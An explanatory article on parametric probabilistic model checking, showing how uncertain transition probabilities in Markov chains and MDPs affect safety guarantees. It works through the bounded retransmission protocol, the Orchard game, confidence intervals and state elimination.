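# Parametric probabilistic model checking: how far a model's probabilities can vary before a safety guarantee fails

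## What a probabilistic guarantee assumes about its model

Parametric probabilistic model checking is a method of formal verification, which means proving mathematically how a system can and cannot behave. To show that a system seldom fails, an engineer usually builds a model in which every random step has a known probability, then computes the chance of failure from that model. In the parametric method, the engineer replaces some of those probabilities with symbols and works out how the chance of failure depends on them. This shows how far the original probabilities could be off before the claim about the system becomes false.

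Engineers often have good reason to doubt a model's probabilities. In *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2019) give component fault rates, molecular reaction rates and packet loss ratios as examples of quantities that engineers know only partly or not at all. Early in a design, a failure rate may be unknown because nobody has chosen the component yet. Badings (2025) argues in a doctoral thesis that such uncertainty becomes inevitable as systems include more physical and AI components, and that many existing algorithms cannot handle it.

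### Guarantees with every probability fixed

The simplest model in the field is the Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The probabilities of the moves from a state add up to one and depend only on that state, not on how the system reached it.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain in which some states have a choice of actions, each with its own probabilities for the next step. The choice can represent a controller's decision or something the modeller cannot predict, such as the order in which a distributed protocol's processes run, an example from *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020). A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Fixing the policy removes the choices and turns the MDP into an ordinary Markov chain.

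*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the children's board game Orchard as an example of an MDP. The players work together to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. Four faces of the die each show a fruit to pick, one moves the raven a step closer, and one shows a basket, which lets the player pick any remaining fruit. Only the basket involves a decision. In a small version of the game, one choice after a basket roll gives the players a 19/24 chance of winning and the other gives 20/27, so the best policy takes the first. The full game has about 22,500 states, and the players win with probability 0.6314 under the best policy.

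That figure is a reachability probability, the probability that the system, starting from its initial state, ever enters one of a chosen set of target states. A guarantee states that the probability of a bad event is at most some threshold, or that the probability of a good event is at least some threshold. If the engineer does not control the choices in an MDP, a safety guarantee has to hold under every policy, so the relevant figure is the highest probability of the bad event under any policy.

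PRISM and Storm are the two model checkers, meaning programs that do this computation, that matter most here. Both accept a compact description of the system and expand it into its full set of states. Write x(s) for the probability of reaching a target from state s. Then x(s) is 1 if s is a target and 0 if no path leads from s to a target. For every other state of a Markov chain,

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′),

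where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving there. With every P(s, s′) a known number, this is a system of linear equations, one per state. In an MDP each equation also takes the maximum (or minimum) over the available actions. The program returns the probability at the initial state, or a yes or no if the user supplied a threshold, and for an MDP it can return a policy that achieves the optimum as well.

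The PRISM manual describes the technique as resting on a "precise mathematical model" of the system. This precision matters because the equations take the probabilities as given. If one of them is wrong, the program still solves the equations correctly, but the answer applies to a different system from the one being checked.

In some cases this matters a lot. Junges and colleagues illustrate it with the Knuth–Yao algorithm, which simulates a six-sided die by repeatedly flipping a fair coin. Suppose a "two" must come up with probability greater than 3/20. With a fair coin the probability is 1/6, so the algorithm passes. If the same algorithm instead alternates between two biased coins, which land heads with probability 2/5 and 7/10, the probability of a "two" drops to 1/10 and the algorithm fails.

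Orchard is just as sensitive to changes in its probabilities. When Volk and colleagues let each face of the die have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, where a fair die has 6/36, the players' best winning chance ranged from 0.4315 with the least favourable die to 0.7961 with the most favourable. They remark that this shift in the die's probabilities affects the outcome much more than the players' strategy does, so a guarantee of at least 0.6 based on the 0.6314 would have relied far more on the die than on the players.

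The same issue arises with guaranteed-safe AI, a research programme that aims to prove that AI systems are safe. Each proof shows that a system is safe relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of its environment. A result that bounds the probability of harm has the same parts as the guarantees above, namely a number, a threshold, and the assumed probabilities from which the number follows. One can therefore also ask how far those probabilities can vary before the bound fails.

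### From numbers to symbols

A parametric Markov chain, or pMC, is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are expressions in unknowns called parameters. The formal definition in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) uses polynomials. In practice, most of the expressions are very simple, such as x and 1 − x for the two transitions that represent flipping a coin of unknown bias.

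An instantiation assigns a number to every parameter, which turns the pMC into an ordinary Markov chain. Some assignments are invalid because they produce probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1, such as 6/5. A region is a set of instantiations, usually a box with a lower and an upper bound for each parameter. Even a small box contains infinitely many instantiations, so one pMC represents an infinite family of Markov chains, and a program cannot answer a question about the whole family by checking each chain individually.

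A parameter may also appear on many transitions, for example when a model uses the same coin or radio link in different states. This makes the analysis harder because, as Jansen and colleagues note, raising a parameter can increase the probability of reaching the target from one state and lower it from another, so the net effect is not obvious from the model.

The solution function is the formula that gives the probability of interest in terms of the parameters. For the die with two coins, which land heads with probabilities x and y, the probability of a "two" is

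f(x, y) = x · (1 − x) · (1 − y) / (1 − x·y).

Two fair coins (x = y = 1/2) give 1/6, and the biased pair (x = 2/5, y = 7/10) gives 1/10, as before. The formula has a denominator because some sequences of flips lead back to an earlier state, and the algorithm may repeat that loop any number of times before it stops. For an MDP, the best policy can change as the parameters change, so the solution function has several pieces, each valid in the part of the parameter space where one policy is optimal. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, say that exact solutions for MDPs take too much computation to be practical.

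The idea of computing such formulas automatically dates from 2004, when Daws proposed treating the transition probabilities as letters of an alphabet. A Markov chain then becomes an automaton, a machine that accepts certain strings of letters. Daws computed a regular expression (a compact description of those strings) and evaluated it to get a formula for the probability. The same year, Lanotte (2004), in *Decidability results for parametric probabilistic transition systems with an application to security*, studied how to choose parameter values that satisfy a property, or that maximise or minimise the probability of reaching a state. The paper applied this to a non-repudiation protocol, seeking values that maximise the chance of the protocol ending with neither participant at an advantage. Lanotte, Maggiolo-Schettini and Troina (2007) published a journal version, *Parametric probabilistic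 transition systems for system design and analysis*.

In the worst case, the regular expression in Daws's method grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states. In *Probabilistic reachability for parametric Markov models* (2010), Hahn, Hermanns and Zhang avoided most of this growth by not using a regular expression. Their algorithm removes states one at a time, a procedure called state elimination, and simplifies the formulas as it goes. They implemented it in PARAM, a tool that reads models in a variant of PRISM's language.

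Jansen and colleagues recall that a reviewer dismissed their first paper on the topic as "a fun problem" with no practical future. The early algorithms could handle only a few parameters, but by 2022, according to their survey, automated analysis could handle models with millions of states and thousands of parameters.

### The bounded retransmission protocol

The bounded retransmission protocol is a small example that can illustrate most of the ideas in this subject. It sends a file over unreliable channels, one chunk at a time, and gives up on a chunk after a limited number of retries. PRISM's case studies include a version with fixed reliabilities of 0.98 for the data channel and 0.99 for the acknowledgement channel. Storm's documentation uses the same model but replaces those two numbers with parameters, pK and pL. It sets the file at two chunks and allows four retransmissions of each,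 so each chunk gets up to five attempts. Storm expands this into a parametric Markov chain (pMC) with 135 states.

In each attempt, the sender puts the chunk on channel K, which delivers it with probability pK and otherwise loses it. If the chunk arrives, the receiver puts an acknowledgement on channel L, which delivers it with probability pL. If either message is lost, the sender times out and tries again. The bad event, "error", occurs when the sender runs out of attempts on some chunk and stops without reporting success.

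The solution function follows in a few lines:

1. An attempt succeeds only if both messages get through, which has probability pK·pL. It fails with probability 1 − pK·pL.
2. The sender gives up on a chunk if all five attempts fail, which has probability (1 − pK·pL)^5.
3. A chunk therefore gets through with probability 1 − (1 − pK·pL)^5.
4. The file gets through only if both chunks do, so that probability is squared.

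Hence

P(error) = 1 − (1 − (1 − pK·pL)^5)^2.

"Error" here means that the sender could not confirm the transmission, even if it worked. The receiver can have the complete file if the last chunk arrives but all the acknowledgements for it are lost and the sender gives up. The model has a separate report for this case, marking the outcome as uncertain, but the formula still counts it as an error.

The formula agrees with the software. For pK = pL = 17/20, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.7225, five attempts all fail with probability about 0.001646, and P(error) is about 0.003288. Storm gives 0.003288421326 at the same values. Its solution function is a long polynomial in pK and pL, and expanding the formula above gives the same coefficients. The derivation works for any number of chunks and retries, so it can also be checked against PRISM's older table. With 16 chunks and two retransmissions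 at reliabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, the corresponding formula gives 4.23 × 10⁻⁴, the same figure PRISM reports.

The failure rate of the two-chunk protocol depends heavily on the assumed channel reliabilities. At 0.98 and 0.99, the protocol fails about once in 21 million files. If only those two numbers change, to 0.85 each, it fails about once in 300 files, or roughly 70,000 times as often.

From here on, the nominal values, at which the original guarantee was computed, are pK = pL = 0.9. An attempt then fails with probability 0.19, and P(error) is about 0.000495. The guarantee is P(error) ≤ 0.01, the threshold that Storm's documentation also uses. The error probability at the nominal values is about a twentieth of this limit.

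The formula also assumes that each attempt is independent of the one before and has the same reliability, though no symbol represents these assumptions. Real wireless links often lose packets in bursts. Junges and colleagues mention a standard model for this, the Gilbert–Elliott model, in which the loss probability depends on which of two conditions the channel is in. No choice of pK and pL turns the protocol model into that one, so to model bursts, a modeller has to add states to the chain. The analysis can then include parameters for those states.

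### Four questions about the parameters

D is the pMC, D[v] is the Markov chain that results from instantiation v, R is a region, and φ is the guarantee. "D[v] ⊨ φ" means that the guarantee holds in that chain. Researchers ask four questions about a guarantee and a region, and the answers are easy to confuse.

**Does some value satisfy the guarantee?** This is the feasibility problem, written ∃v ∈ R: D[v] ⊨ φ. One such value is enough to show that the answer is yes. For the region in which pK and pL both lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and the threshold 0.01, Storm returned pK = pL = 17/20 as a witness within milliseconds. A designer who is free to choose the channels can use that answer directly. It is much less useful to someone who has to use existing channels, because those channels may not satisfy the guarantee.

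**Region verification** checks whether all values in the region satisfy the property, written ∀v ∈ R: D[v] ⊨ φ. A safety claim under uncertainty needs this check. Testing individual values can refute the claim by finding one violation, but it can't prove the claim, however many values pass. The region just mentioned fails because at pK = pL = 0.1 an attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, and P(error) is about 0.998.

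Region verification can be restated as a feasibility problem, because the guarantee holds throughout R exactly when no value in R violates it. If the answer is "no", R may contain both good and bad values or only bad ones, and telling which requires a further check with the guarantee negated. How much a "yes" establishes depends on how the tool reached it. According to its manual, PRISM's parametric mode decides whether a property holds in a region by testing the region's edges and some random points, five by default. The manual calls the result approximate, and this testing does not prove that the property holds for all values in the region.

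To find which parameter values satisfy the guarantee, we split R into the set where it holds, {v ∈ R : D[v] ⊨ φ}, and the set where it fails. A solution function gives a short description of these sets. For the protocol, the guarantee holds for all pairs (pK, pL) in R with 1 − (1 − (1 − pK·pL)^5)^2 ≤ 0.01. This formula depends only on the product pK·pL, so the boundary is a curve along which that product is constant. In bigger models, the formula can be too large to compute or use. The usual compromise is then to cover most of the region, say 95% of its volume, with boxes proved safe or unsafe, and leave the rest as unknown.

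**Which value is worst?** For a bad event, the worst value is the v in R that maximises the probability. Finding it also settles region verification, because all of R is safe exactly when the worst value is safe. In the protocol, P(error) falls whenever either channel gets more reliable, so the worst point of a box is the corner where both reliabilities are lowest. If pK and pL lie anywhere between 0.85 and 0.95, P(error) is at most 0.003288, the figure Storm printed for 17/20, so the guarantee holds for the entire box.

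Checking only the corners of a region can miss the worst case, however, as the two-coin die shows. Jansen and colleagues use a region in which x ranges from 1/10 to 9/10 and y from 3/4 to 5/6. Suppose that rolling a "two" is the bad event. Its probability never exceeds 0.07 at the four corners, but it reaches a maximum of 1/9, about 0.11, at x = 2/3, well inside the range. If the safety threshold were 0.1, a check of the corners alone would wrongly classify the region as safe.

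For an MDP, each of these questions also needs a quantifier over policies, and the order of the two quantifiers can matter. "For every v there is a policy that meets the guarantee" is weaker than "one policy meets the guarantee for every v". The weaker statement is enough if the controller will learn the true parameter values before it has to act; otherwise, the stronger one is necessary.

Jansen and colleagues explain that feasibility for pMCs is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root, even for chains without loops whose transition probabilities are no more complicated than x and 1 − x. For a fixed number of parameters, the problem can be solved in polynomial time in the size of the model, so much of the difficulty comes from having many parameters. The answer also depends on the region chosen. The protocol's guarantee fails when the reliabilities may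 lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 and holds when they may lie anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, and an engineer cannot determine from the model which range is right.

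## Choosing the parameters and the range each may take

Before any parametric analysis, the analyst must decide which of the model's probabilities to replace with parameters and how far each parameter may vary. If either decision is wrong, the analyst can correctly prove that the model meets a guarantee that the real system does not meet.

### Which numbers become symbols

The probabilities to replace with parameters are those estimated from measurements, data sheets or someone's judgement. Others are fixed by design. If a protocol picks one of four time slots with a sound random number generator, each slot has probability 1/4, and an engineer learns little by varying it.

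In *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties*, Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2015) choose the parameters for a Markov chain model of a web application. The model's ten states follow a request through servers, caches and a database. Three are end states, two have fixed transition probabilities, and the other five have unknown ones. For example, how often a cache already holds the requested content depends on what users ask for.

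It also helps to choose parameters that match the quantities that were measured. An engineer who has tested the two channels of the retransmission protocol separately needs both pK and pL. One who has only a log of successful and failed attempts can't tell the channels apart, and should replace the product pK·pL with a single parameter q, the probability that an attempt succeeds. Making every number in a model a parameter would avoid these choices, but it would make the analysis harder, and each parameter would need a defensible range.

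### One shared parameter or many separate intervals

Channel K may carry up to ten messages in one run of the protocol, and the model uses the same parameter, pK, for each, so it treats the channel as equally reliable every time. Alternatively, each transition can have its own parameter. Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017), in *Parametric Markov Chains*, define an interval Markov chain as a pMC with one parameter per transition and a lower and upper bound on each parameter. The probabilities leaving a state must still add up to one, but errors in one state's probabilities do not constrain those in another's.

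An example from Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, shows how much this can matter. Two companies share a river, and at each step each company either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. When only one of them treats it, water of normal quality becomes high quality with probability 0.5, and water of high quality stays high with probability 0.75. Berthon and colleagues then add a single parameter x, between 0 and 0.25, which raises the first probability and lowers the second. If the water starts at normal quality and the same company treats its wastewater twice, the quality is high after two steps with probability

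(0.5 + x) · (0.75 − x).

This is 0.375 at both ends of the range and slightly more in between, so one company can guarantee 0.375 by itself. If each transition instead has its own parameter with the same range, the worst case becomes 0.5 followed by 0.5, and the company can guarantee only 0.25.

If one physical cause in the river drives both changes, 0.375 is correct, because the two probabilities never take their bad values together. If they can change separately, 0.375 is too optimistic. Wrongly sharing a parameter leaves out combinations that can occur, so an analyst may prove a guarantee that is false. Using separate parameters when the probabilities do change together adds combinations that cannot occur, and the analyst may then fail to prove a true guarantee. That is a much less serious mistake for a safety claim, so sharing a parameter needs a positive reason, such as two transitions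 that use the same physical component under the same conditions.

In the retransmission protocol, the worst case is the same whether all attempts share one parameter or each has its own. Lower reliability at any attempt makes an error more likely, so the worst case has every attempt at the lowest value. The earlier result for reliabilities between 0.85 and 0.95 therefore also covers a channel whose reliability drifts within those limits during a transfer, but not a burst of interference that temporarily pushes it below 0.85.

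Using separate parameters does not imply that the errors are statistically independent, although calling the parameters "independent" can suggest it. A box for pK and pL contains every combination of their values, including the corner where the same interference makes both channels bad.

Researchers on robust MDPs, in which the transition probabilities can be anything in a given set, face the same trade-off. They call a model (s, a)-rectangular if each pair of a state and an action has its own separate set of possible probabilities, as in an MDP with intervals. According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), models without this property give less pessimistic results but are harder to solve. Berthon and colleagues give upper bounds on the difficulty of checking that a reachability guarantee holds under every policy:

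| How the probabilities may vary | Difficulty of the check |
|---|---|
| Each within its own interval | polynomial time |
| Through a fixed number of shared parameters | in both NP and co-NP |
| Through any number of shared parameters | as a statement about all real values of many variables |

Parameter lifting, a method for proving regions safe, treats a shared parameter as if each state had its own copy because the analysis then takes less computation.

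An interval can also mean either that a transition has one fixed but unknown probability, or that its probability can take a new value in the interval at every visit. In *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time*, de Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2014) use the second interpretation and point out that the resulting process need not be a Markov chain, since the probabilities can depend on the whole history. For reachability, both interpretations give the same highest and lowest probabilities, according to a proof by Chen and colleagues that Calinescu and colleagues cite. A reachability guarantee that holds for all fixed probabilities in the intervals therefore also holds when the probabilities change within them.

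### Values that add or remove a transition

An instantiation is well-defined if it yields a valid Markov chain, and graph-preserving if it also leaves the set of possible transitions unchanged. For a coin with probabilities x and 1 − x, every x from 0 to 1 is well-defined, but 0 and 1 are not graph-preserving because each makes one outcome impossible.

Many algorithms require graph-preserving regions, in which the same transitions exist throughout. Junges and colleagues show that a program can check this in polynomial time if the region and the transition probabilities are linear and the probabilities visibly add up to one, as x and 1 − x do. If a region fails the check, they split it. For a small chain with two parameters that may each range from 0 to 1, they get nine pieces: the interior of the square, its four sides and its four corners. Each piece is graph-preserving, so the program can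 analyse it with its own, possibly smaller, chain.

A chain with two states shows why this is necessary. From the first state, the system moves to a bad state with probability e and otherwise stays where it is. Let x be the probability of ever reaching the bad state. Then

x = e + (1 − e) · x, which simplifies to e · x = e.

For any e above 0, the only solution is x = 1. The system can fail at every step, so the probability of avoiding failure for n steps, (1 − e)^n, shrinks to zero as n grows. If e = 0, every value of x solves the equation, and the true probability is 0 because no path leads to the bad state. The guarantee "the probability of the bad state is at most 0.01" is therefore true at e = 0 and false at e = 0.000001.

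This jump may not appear in the formula. Eliminating the loop gives e / (1 − (1 − e)), which a program simplifies to the constant 1. That constant is the correct solution function for every graph-preserving value of e, but it is wrong at e = 0.

Jansen and colleagues note that solution functions are continuous for chains without cycles, but otherwise only lower semi-continuous. Where such a function jumps, its value is never above the values it approaches nearby. If the function gives the probability of a bad event, a model that sets a transition probability to zero can therefore greatly understate the risk at neighbouring values, but it cannot overstate it in the same way.

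Sometimes the jump occurs because the property has no time limit. With e = 0.000001, the probability of failure within 1,000 steps is just under 0.001, and it falls smoothly to 0 as e does. Adding a way out of the loop also removes the jump. If the system moves to a permanently safe state with probability 0.01 per step, the probability of ever failing is e / (e + 0.01), or about 0.0001 for the same e. The retransmission protocol has no such jump because the sender gives up after five attempts.

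Probabilities set to exactly 0 or 1 therefore need separate scrutiny. Most of the zeros in a model are transitions that the modeller left out, so they are easy to miss. They have no symbol, so no region over the existing parameters tests them, however wide it is. Calinescu and colleagues consider the structure of a model much easier to get right than its probabilities, which is reasonable for software with a known control flow. But in a model of a physical environment, a missing transition may only mean that nobody has seen the event yet.

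One response is to let every probability vary, including the zeros. Berthon and colleagues do this in a second version of the river model, where each probability can differ from its original value by up to 0.05. In the original model, high-quality water always drops to normal if both companies discharge, but in the new version it may drop straight to low. A company acting alone can also no longer guarantee that normal water becomes high in the next step with probability at least 0.5, because that probability may now be 0.45. The two companies together can still guarantee a probability of 0.95.

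Giving every missing transition a small probability has a drawback, because some of those transitions are impossible. In the retransmission protocol, a perturbation of 0.05 on every pair of states would let a sender that has already given up report success. It makes more sense to go through the missing transitions, keep the zeros that follow from logic or the program's code, and add a parameter where the zero is based only on experience.

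### Getting a range from data

Suppose an engineer sends 1,000 test messages over channel K and 900 arrive. The estimate of pK is 0.9, but the true value could be somewhat higher or lower. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. For n independent trials with success probability p and observed frequency p̂,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives

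t = √(ln(2 / 0.05) / (2n)),

which is about 0.043 for n = 1,000. The range for pK at 95% confidence is then 0.9 ± 0.043. The confidence refers to the procedure: if many engineers repeated the experiment, at least 95% of them would get a range that contains the true value.

The protocol has two channels, and the guarantee depends on both ranges containing the true values. If each range has a 5% chance of missing the true value, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the engineer allows each range only a 2.5% chance of missing. This union bound holds even if the errors in the two experiments are related. With 900 deliveries out of 1,000 on each channel, both ranges become 0.9 ± 0.047. The resulting box runs from 0.853 to 0.947 in each direction, so it lies inside the box from 0.85 to 0.95, and the guarantee P(error) ≤ 0.01 holds throughout it.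 The engineer can also compare 0.047 with the margin, which is the largest deviation at which the guarantee still holds.

Extra parameters widen the ranges slowly. With 100 parameters and 1,000 trials for each, the same calculation gives ± 0.064. Splitting a fixed amount of data among the parameters widens the ranges more. If the engineer gives each of ten transitions its own parameter and has only 100 trials for each, the ranges grow to ± 0.173. Pooling all 1,000 trials under one shared parameter narrows the range to ± 0.043, but this range is valid only if the ten transitions have the same probability.

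Hoeffding's inequality is simple but gives wide intervals. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution and also guarantees at least the stated confidence. For 900 successes in 1,000 trials, it runs from about 0.880 to 0.918, less than half the width of Hoeffding's interval. The paper concerns a perception system whose chance of detecting an object differs between groups of situations. It replaces each group's single estimate with an interval and uses a union bound to divide the permitted error among the groups, so that the final model-checking result has the confidence the user asked for.

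If an event never occurs in 1,000 trials, its estimated probability is 0, but an event with a probability of 0.003 would also fail to occur in 1,000 trials about 5% of the time. An engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 0.003. In the two-state example, the system never reaches the bad state if the probability is 0, but is certain to reach it eventually if the probability is 0.003.

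These ranges cover only sampling error. They assume that the trials were independent and that the system will operate under the test conditions. If the engineer tested the radio in an empty laboratory, more trials won't make the range valid for a crowded factory. An engineer who doubts that the conditions will match has to widen the range by judgement and should say so next to the result. A range also doesn't show which of its values are more likely, which requires a distribution over the parameters.

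### Carrying the uncertainty through to the guarantee

FACT is a tool that automates the path from observations to a verified property. Its input is a pMC, a property, a confidence level and counts of how often each uncertain transition occurred. Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016), in *FACT*, describe four steps:

1. Compute the solution function with PRISM.
2. Compute confidence intervals for the unknown probabilities. The intervals for transitions that leave the same state must hold together.
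3. Find the lowest and highest values of the solution function within those intervals, with the probabilities from each state adding up to one.
4. If necessary, look for a better way to divide the permitted error between the states, and repeat.

The two values from the third step form a confidence interval for the property itself. FACT multiplies the states' confidence levels, which requires observations of different states to be statistically independent.

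Calinescu and colleagues check whether the web application answers at least the required 2% of requests without using the web server or the file server. The solution function is the product of two probabilities: that a request is for static content, and that the cache already holds this content. Of the 5,884 requests in the log, 3,174 were for static content, and the cache held the content for 187 of those. These counts give an estimate of about 3.2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.95% to 4.61%, which is too wide to establish whether the application meets the requirement. After the fourth step, the interval narrows to between 2.08% and 4.49%, and Calinescu and colleagues conclude that it does.

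That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because FACT's proof applies to a division of the error that is fixed in advance, whereas the search tries many divisions on the same data and keeps the one with the narrowest interval. When a requirement passes only after the search, and by less than a tenth of a percentage point, collecting more data would be better than relying on the search.

The closer the true value is to a requirement's threshold, the more data is needed to check the requirement. For one requirement of the web application, the true value was more than 0.04 from the threshold, and 10,000 observations from each uncertain state were enough to confirm it at 99% confidence. For another, the gap was less than 0.005, and only the largest of the four sample sizes that Calinescu and colleagues tried, 100,000, was enough.

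In their second case study, a designer has to set how often a node in a wireless sensor network communicates. The node uses too much energy in normal operation if it communicates too often, and too much when starting up if it communicates too rarely. With the success rate of 0.794 estimated from 1,000 observations, any interval between communication rounds from 6 to 20 seconds appears to satisfy both energy limits. At 99% confidence, FACT confirms this only for intervals from 8 to 14 seconds. A designer who relied on the single estimate could have chosen 18 seconds without adequate evidence that the node would stay within its limits.

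FACT can also handle transitions that nobody has observed, if the user includes them. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) gives such rare but possible events as the reason for using intervals instead of single estimates. Users may be tempted to leave them out because they can slow the analysis. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), which applies FACT to a system that steers by camera, states that every transition with zero observations should technically have a parameter, but including those parameters increased the analysis time from 5.8 to 140.7 seconds.

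### One policy for all values, or a new policy for each

If the model is a parametric MDP, the analyst also has to decide whether the policy may depend on the parameters. Suppose a sender can use one of two routes, and exactly one of them is working. The first is working with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The value of p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the guarantee is that the message arrives with probability at least 0.5.

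For every value of p, some policy meets the guarantee (∀p ∃policy), because one of the two routes always works with probability at least 0.5. But always using the first route violates the guarantee when p = 0.3, and always using the second violates it when p = 0.7, so ∃policy ∀p is false for policies that always pick the same route. Flipping a fair coin to choose the route meets the guarantee for every p, since the message then arrives with probability exactly 0.5.

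Junges and colleagues call a policy robust if it works for every value in a region, and they point out two difficulties that the example also illustrates. An analyst can't find a robust policy by splitting the region and solving each piece separately. The first route is good enough for p from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second for p from 0.3 to 0.5, but this does not give one route that works for both halves. A robust policy may also need memory. If the sender has many messages to send, earlier failures are evidence about p, and a policy that uses them can do better than one that ignores them.

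The two questions have different answers because the routes share a parameter. If each route had its own parameter, ranging from 0.3 to 0.7, both could equal 0.3 at once. No policy would meet the guarantee in that case, so the answer to both questions would be no.

A deployed system normally runs one policy without knowing the true parameter values, so its guarantee should have the form ∃policy ∀p. The task is easier if the policy already exists, because the analyst can fix it in the model, which turns the parametric MDP into a pMC, and then check the whole region. This also works for a controller that estimates the parameters as it runs, if the model includes the controller's memory. The weaker form, ∀p ∃policy, suits only a system that learns the values before it has to act. When the environment makes the choices and the guarantee must hold under all of them, the order of the quantifiers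 does not matter because both are universal.

Published definitions do not always make clear which form they use. Berthon and colleagues set out to verify robust strategies, which achieve a goal despite perturbations. But their formal definition requires the formula to hold for each valuation of the parameters, and the existence of a suitable strategy is part of that formula. Read literally, this allows a different strategy for each valuation. Both readings give the same answer in their river example, because a company that wants clean water in the next step should treat its wastewater whatever the perturbation.

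## Computing an exact formula for the probability

The solution function for the retransmission protocol took only four lines to derive, because all attempts are alike and the protocol never returns to an earlier state. Most models are less regular, so a program has to compute the formula. The usual algorithm is state elimination, which removes states one at a time and adjusts the remaining transitions to preserve the probability of reaching the target. At the end, a single transition leads from the initial state to the target, and the expression on it is the solution function.

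### Removing one state at a time

Jansen and colleagues give a small chain as an example. From the initial state s1, the system moves to s2 with probability x and otherwise fails for good. From s2, it goes back to s1 with probability y and otherwise reaches the target. If p1 and p2 are the probabilities of reaching the target from s1 and s2, then

p1 = x · p2

p2 = y · p1 + (1 − y).

State elimination solves this in two steps:

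1. Bypass s2. Each path through s2 becomes one direct transition, whose probability is the product of the two it replaces. The path from s1 to s2 and back becomes a self-loop on s1 with probability xy, and the path from s1 through s2 to the target becomes a transition with probability x(1 − y). Nothing passes through s2 any more, so the algorithm deletes it.
2. Remove the self-loop. The system may go round the loop any number of times before it leaves, so it reaches the target with probability x(1 − y) · (1 + xy + (xy)² + …). The infinite sum equals 1 / (1 − xy). Removing the loop therefore means dividing the other transitions out of s1 by 1 − xy.

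The result is

f(x, y) = x(1 − y) / (1 − xy).

In a larger chain, the algorithm repeats this for every state except the initial state and the targets. If the state it is about to bypass has a self-loop, it removes the loop first. Hahn and colleagues combine both steps in one update. To remove a state s, they replace P(a, b), for every state a that leads to s and every state b that s leads to, with

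P(a, b) + P(a, s) · P(s, b) / (1 − P(s, s)).

The procedure performs Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, on the chain's graph. Substituting the equation for p2 into the one for p1 gives p1 = xy · p1 + x(1 − y), where xy is the probability of the self-loop from step 1. Collecting the p1 terms and dividing by 1 − xy corresponds to step 2.

Programs usually shrink the chain before computing the formula. The graph alone determines which states are certain to reach the target and which can never reach it, and *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* (2025) merges each of these two groups into a single state.

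Hahn and colleagues prove that the formula is correct at all valid parameter values for which every state left after this clean-up can still reach the target. In the small chain, this covers y = 0, even though that value removes a transition, but not x = y = 1, where the system moves between s1 and s2 forever and the formula becomes 0/0. Near that point, tiny changes in the parameters can switch the probability of reaching the target between 0 and 1. The probability is 1 if x = 1 and y is just below 1, but 0 if y = 1 and x is just below 1.

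### Reading the limits off the formula

Suppose the guarantee is that the system reaches the target with probability at least 3/4. Multiplying f ≥ 3/4 by 4(1 − xy), which is positive, gives

4x(1 − y) ≥ 3(1 − xy).

This simplifies to x(4 − y) ≥ 3, so the guarantee holds exactly when

x ≥ 3 / (4 − y).

For y = 0.1, x must be at least 3/3.9, or about 0.769. If the nominal values are x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, the probability of reaching the target is about 0.89, but that figure alone doesn't show how far x and y can vary. The inequality shows that x can fall by about 0.13 before the guarantee fails if y stays at 0.1. The margin for y is much larger, since y can rise from 0.1 to about 0.667 if x stays at 0.9. If x is below 0.75, the guarantee fails for every value of y.

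### Why the formulas grow

Formulas for larger chains are rarely this short, partly because their length depends on the order in which the algorithm removes states. Removing a state with ten predecessors and ten successors can create a hundred new transitions, while removing one with a single predecessor and a single successor creates at most one. Finding the best order is NP-hard for a closely related problem on automata, so tools use rules of thumb to choose the order.

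A bad order can make state elimination much slower. Hutschenreiter and colleagues timed different orders on the retransmission protocol with 128 chunks and two retransmissions. The best order took 0.71 seconds, the slowest to finish took 1,317 seconds, and at least one other exceeded the 30-minute limit. Gainer, Hahn and Schewe (2018) tested four models in *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains* and found that working backwards from the target was generally a good choice.

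Common factors are another cause of growth. Each update multiplies and adds fractions, and unless the program cancels the factors that the numerator and denominator share, both can become exponentially large. Cancelling them requires computing a greatest common divisor, which is slow for polynomials in several variables.

Fraction-free Gaussian elimination avoids the problem. To eliminate an unknown from two equations without creating fractions, a program can multiply each equation by the other's coefficient and subtract. Done naively, this can double the degree of the polynomials at every step, so ten steps could multiply it by 1,024. The one-step version of the method also divides each new coefficient by a coefficient from the previous step:

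new a(i, j) = [a(m, m) · a(i, j) − a(i, m) · a(m, j)] / a(m−1, m−1).

A theorem guarantees that this division leaves no remainder, so the program doesn't have to search for a common factor. After ten steps, the degree is at most 11 times the original. The method goes back at least to Camille Jordan (1838–1922), but Hutschenreiter and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied it to parametric Markov chains before.

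They tested the fraction-free method on chains in which every state can move to every other and nearly every transition has its own parameter. With 30 parameters, the three standard methods took between 40 and 59 seconds and spent more than 99% of that time finding common divisors. The fraction-free method took 0.12 seconds, plus 1.6 seconds to simplify the final fractions. Only the fraction-free method finished within 30 minutes with 42 parameters, and no method did with 56.

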